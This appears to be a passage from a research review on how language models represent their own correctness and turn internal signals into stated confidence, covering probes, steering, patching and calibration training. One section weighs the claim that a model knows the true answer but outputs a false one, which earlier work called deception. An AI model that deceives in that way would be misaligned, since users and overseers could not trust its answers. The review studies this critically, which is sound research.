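Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and the model's uncertainty has correlations of 0.6 with the score and 0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is then only 0.14, so most of the probe's apparent success came from uncertainty that the output already showed.

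In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the hidden state. Also controlling for the entropy of the output reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and length removed an average of 60.3 percent of the correlation (range 44 to 76 percent).

A further control used a small network trained to predict the loss from the last hidden state. In some models, a middle-layer probe still added information that this network did not recover. Of the results here, this one most favours the output subsystem account, because it suggests that information about likely errors becomes harder to read towards the end of the network. In other models, the extra signal nearly disappeared. Three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10, compared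 with 0.21 to 0.38 for six other configurations. One model with this 24-layer configuration had a stronger signal early in training and lost it as its predictions improved.

Carmichael also found little remaining signal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which seems to contradict the large margins on PopQA and TriviaQA. The results may differ because most of Llama's information about correctness also reaches its output probabilities, which Kazei's baselines omit. Predicting a token of Wikipedia is also a different task from answering a factual question, so the results may not be comparable.

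### Whether the model uses the information

None of these baselines tests whether information about correctness affects the model's behaviour. Kazei tested this by changing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states just before it answered. One direction in those states separated questions that the model would refuse from those that it would answer wrongly. A strong push towards refusal made 97 to 100 percent of previously wrong answers begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", although only 30 percent became actual refusals. But pushing along the correctness direction changed few answers, and pushes towards and away from correctness had similar effects.

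The model therefore seems to use the information about refusal, but there is no such evidence that it uses the information about correctness. This doesn't prove the model ignores it. Kazei notes that any refusal can start with the same few words, while a right answer needs a particular fact, which a single direction can't supply. The result is also in tension with studies that report that similar pushes make models more truthful.

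P(True) is better evidence than a probe's success that a model uses the information. P(True) is itself an output, so the information must affect the model's behaviour when someone asks it to judge an answer. It was the best external score for every model and type of question that Gekhman and colleagues tested, so models could often judge an answer better than their probability of writing it would suggest. This result fits Elga and Rayo's idea of fragmentation more closely than a probe's success does, because a model may recognise in one situation an answer that it can't produce in another. This can happen without a late stage that distorts a finished answer.

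### Whether the disagreement is between two verdicts

Some early studies compared the gap between probes and outputs to deception, on the grounds that the model represents the truth but outputs something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this idea in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They divided the cases in which a probe did better than the output into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
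- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each better on different questions.
- In what earlier work called deception, the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

Only the last kind looks like a verdict that the output contradicts. It was rare on two of the three question sets but more common on CREAK, a set of true and false statements. GPT-J's output was right on 50.4 percent of these statements, no better than guessing, while the probe was right on 71.0 percent. But the probe also made many errors, and the researchers thought a better prompt could change the pattern substantially.

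On the other two sets, the probe's advantage was between 0.7 and 4.5 points. Much of its advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, not from a larger number of confident right answers. Combining the probe with the output beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the probe missed some of what the output contained.

Training also explains part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than a probe of the original model on two of the sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Their probes used the final hidden state of the last layer, so no later layer could have distorted the information. Probes of other layers did about equally well.

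Predicting an error also doesn't require having a better answer. The probes of Li and colleagues and of Kazei estimate whether an answer is or will be wrong, and Carmichael's probe estimates how badly the model will predict a token. A hidden state could make all of these predictions possible just by representing that a question is difficult, without favouring any other answer. These studies support the claim that hidden states contain information about correctness, though how much varies between models and baselines. They can't show that a hidden state holds a verdict that the output contradicts.

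The ranking experiments come closer, because they compare answers to the same question. To test for a verdict, one could take the questions where the probe ranked first an answer the model never generated, and read the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. If that state already favoured "Volvo Buses", copying it into another prompt should make the model more likely to write that name or otherwise use the fact. Removing the late layers should then also make the right answer more likely, if those layers kept it out of the output.

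## How models turn an internal signal into stated confidence

A model asked for the capital of Australia may give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and, when asked how sure it is, write "90%". The first number comes from the softmax at the position where the answer begins. The second is a token the model generates at a later position, where it might give "90" a probability of 0.4, "95" 0.35 and "80" 0.25. Stated confidence can also be a phrase. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is prompted to rate an earlier answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

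The architecture has no mechanism for copying the probability of an answer into the confidence the model states. Later positions can attend to hidden states at the answer's position, but the model computes the probability only after the last layer and doesn't pass it to later positions. Entropy neurons in the last MLP can therefore lower the probability of "Canberra" without affecting the "90%" that follows, as long as the model still outputs "Canberra".

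Pretraining rewards calibrated token probabilities, but it rewards a stated confidence level only for matching the one the writer chose. If people who write "90% sure" are right 70% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will be just as overconfident.

### Tracing the path by patching

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 61, produces its stated confidence. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, and then asked for a confidence rating. The positions that mattered most were the line break after the answer and the final colon, where the model outputs its rating.

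In one experiment, researchers took the hidden state at the line break after the answer to a question with a low confidence rating and copied it into the same position for a question with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the low rating. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden state, worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the colon. The signal therefore seems to form just after the answer and then move to the colon. It doesn't depend on the request for a rating, because that request comes after the line break.

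With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the rating in up to 21 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent for a control position. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed the rating no more often than the control did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, probably because the signal can also travel through the words in between.

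This signal contains information that the token probabilities don't. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38 percent at layer 40. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for token probability, so this evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate, and some of the extra variance may reflect the model's habits in stating confidence.

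The swap changes a judgement about an answer the model has already given. Epistemic akrasia also involves one attitude about another, but a low rating alone doesn't make a model akratic. For example, someone who has to name a capital can give their best guess and reasonably add that it is probably wrong.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets, covering maths, general knowledge and common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for a solution, and a probe on the resulting hidden states predicted how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts. Another prompt asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, and a second probe predicted that rating. In Qwen2.5-7B,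 the first probe explained up to 55 percent of the variance on new questions and the second up to 85 percent, but the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar report that the two directions were nearly orthogonal in all three models and on all four question sets.

To test whether the confidence direction affects a model's confidence ratings, researchers gave the model the same question with different instructions, some demanding extreme caution. They then subtracted the model's average internal state when it gave low ratings from its average state when it gave high ones. Adding or subtracting multiples of the resulting vector moved Mistral-7B's average rating on maths problems from 65 percent to between 23 and 99 percent. A vector built from maths problems also shifted ratings on the other question sets, though only weakly in Qwen.

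The researchers then used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each question and steered the model towards it. Calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percent in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 percent in Qwen. But the better estimates came from the probe, which the researchers had trained on correct answers, and printing its number might have worked as well. The experiment shows that the direction controls the rating, but not that the model itself connects the rating with the accuracy signal.

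#### What orthogonality shows

Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Near-orthogonality is therefore normal for unrelated features and doesn't require a dedicated confidence system. It is also closely tied to the miscalibration it is meant to explain. If the entries of the hidden state $x$ were uncorrelated and had equal variance, any two probe directions would satisfy

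$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \text{corr}(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x)$$

Real hidden states only roughly resemble this case, but when ratings barely track accuracy, their directions will tend to be perpendicular whatever the cause.

Perpendicular directions can carry the same information. For example, if every state contained equal amounts of two such directions, reading either one would give the same number. Miao and Ungar tested for this overlap by removing ten dimensions that predicted accuracy. The rating probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its explained variance, so the ratings contain little of the accuracy signal in linear form. The same heads and neurons could still write to both directions. Showing that the two systems are separate would require switching off the components behind one and finding that the other still works.

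#### Solving and rating in one response

A third, joint prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. This time the researchers subtracted the model's average state at low confidence from its average state at high confidence, and did the same for low and high accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt. Steering the rating under the joint prompt also made the model's solutions less accurate.

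Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. However, the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore could not have caused the reversal, though the instruction to do both tasks could have. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of interference, and suggests that rating and solving are not fully separable within one response.

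### Components that raise the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce high confidence ratings in Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one before asking for a rating, and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered its confidence. They estimated how much each component contributed to the drop. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, most of the top ten components were MLPs in layers 24 to 35. Eight of the top ten on one question set were also in the top ten on the other two. Only three were among the top ten for recalling the answer.

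Replacing the outputs of the top ten components with averages lowered Llama's calibration error on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018. Calibration error can fall this far even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so this result shows only that the components control the confidence rating.

These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is right. Zhao and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the logits of high and low ratings, and selected cases in which replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered confidence. In Qwen, the right answer lowered the gap by 8.50, another plausible wrong answer by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase by 8.68. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most influential components were all different. The model may therefore have both a tendency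 to be more confident in its own answers and a separate response to better ones.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to improve the stated confidence of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A right answer with stated confidence $p$ earned $2p - p^2$, and a wrong one earned $-p^2$. If the answer is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

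$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = a$. After training, average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, close to the model's accuracy of 0.36, and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the confidence token through the layers. In the untrained model, high numbers had most of the probability by the last layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers moved much of that probability to low numbers when the answer was wrong. They conclude that the internal signal was already present before training, and that training changed how the late layers turn it into words.

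Their data support the first part of this conclusion. In a related task, a probe on the untrained model's hidden states flagged 86 percent of wrong answers and 28 percent of right ones. A classifier that used only surface features of the response flagged 96 percent of the wrong answers, but also 83 percent of the right ones. With training, the correlation between stated confidence and how often the model got a question right rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so training did more than lower every rating.

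The evidence that the mapping happens in late layers is weaker. The lens readings could change late even if training changed how middle layers bring the signal to this position. The measured similarity between hidden states before and after training was close to its maximum at every layer, even though the ratings changed greatly. The measure must therefore have failed to detect the relevant difference, so it can't show where that difference arose.

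Patching the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching random positions in the reasoning had a larger one. This suggests that the model builds its confidence over many earlier tokens, as in Gemma. But if the patched state belonged to the digit itself, patching it could not have changed that digit, because the model computes this state only after choosing the digit.

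Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker pays off whenever the chance of being right is below 57 percent:

$$3.5a > 5a - 2(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a < \tfrac{4}{7}$$

On average, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 46 to 82 percent, while the share of right answers with it rose from 3 to 36 percent. The gap between the two shares hardly changed, so the model seems mainly to have learned to use the marker more often.

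### What a forecasting model already states

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. Probes that predicted whether a forecast would be right did best at layers 19 to 24 of the model's 36. Even before the model began to reason, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.76. The prompt contains news articles, and the model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when they mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26 to 33 percent otherwise. An early probe could therefore do well just by detecting whether the articles contain a likely answer.

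The researchers compared probes with stated confidence in this model and in two general-purpose models whose weights they left unchanged. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 75.6 | 75.8 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 76.8 | 66.9 | 5.4 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78.3 | 69.1 | 10.2 | 25.5 |

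The forecaster's stated confidence distinguishes right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe does, but the forecaster is overconfident when it gives high ratings. When it stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time. Rescaling the stated numbers might correct much of this overconfidence without reading any hidden states. In a maths experiment, rescaled ratings from a model trained for calibration had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for a probe.

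The GLM probes also distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the stated ratings do. After the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed an answer or probability, the advantage remained clear only in GLM-4.5-Air. This fits the idea that suitable training connects an existing signal to words, but the models also differ in size and family.

The researchers removed the reasoning step from a related forecaster with 32 billion parameters. Its average stated confidence per question hardly changed, and the rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main test set. The reasoning therefore contributes little to the stated confidence.

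### Whether models only imitate how people express confidence

Perhaps models state confidence by imitating how confidently people write about each subject, without using any internal signal of their own reliability. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work that concluded that stated confidence mimics the language of the training text.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation in models that take images and text. As they hid more of a model's reasoning and answer from the step that states confidence, the stated confidence fell modestly at first, then rose when they hid everything. Replacing the model's description of the image left its confidence nearly unchanged in about 40 percent of comparisons before calibration training and in 82 to 90 percent after it. A model can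 apparently become well calibrated by learning which kinds of questions are hard, without checking the answer it gave.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated whether training texts about the question or training texts containing confidence language had more influence on a model's confidence rating. Texts about the question had more influence 0.78 times as often as texts containing confidence language in OLMo2-13B, which suggests that this model imitates confidence language, but 1.42 times as often in OLMo2-7B. The ratios were almost the same, 0.75 and 1.41, when Xia and colleagues left the rating out of the calculation. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it may mean that the method mostly measures influence on the rest of the exchange.

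The swaps in Gemma rule out the simplest version of imitation, in which the rating depends only on the wording of the question and answer. They don't show whether the swapped state represents an estimate of the model's own reliability or of how sure a person would sound when giving that answer. Letter counting could distinguish the two, because it is easy for people but not for many models. A model that counts letters badly would give its counts high ratings if it imitated people, and low ratings if it used an estimate of its own reliability.

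### Stated confidence and token probability on the five tests

| Question | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Steering a signal of surprise changes it; steering a representation of entropy hardly does | Swapping the state after the answer changes it |
| Removal | Ablating entropy neurons leaves nearly all answers intact | Changing it can't alter an earlier answer, but steering it in a joint response lowers accuracy |
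| Content | Rescaling works the same way on any subject | Many of the same components and steering vectors work across question sets |
| Direction | Late layers often improve calibration in English and worsen it in many other languages | Ratings are often too high, but no experiment shows that late layers spoil better ones |
| Information | Signals from earlier layers help set it | Little of the accuracy signal reaches the rating in some untrained models |

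A model can state its confidence in a separate step after the answer, so stated confidence looks more like the product of a separate system than token probability does. The separation is between positions in the text, however, not between middle and late layers. In Gemma, the signal reaches the colon by about layer 36 of 62, well before the last quarter of the network. The components in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model act later and may help turn such a signal into a number. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular at every layer, so reading the rating from an earlier layer would probably not make it more accurate.
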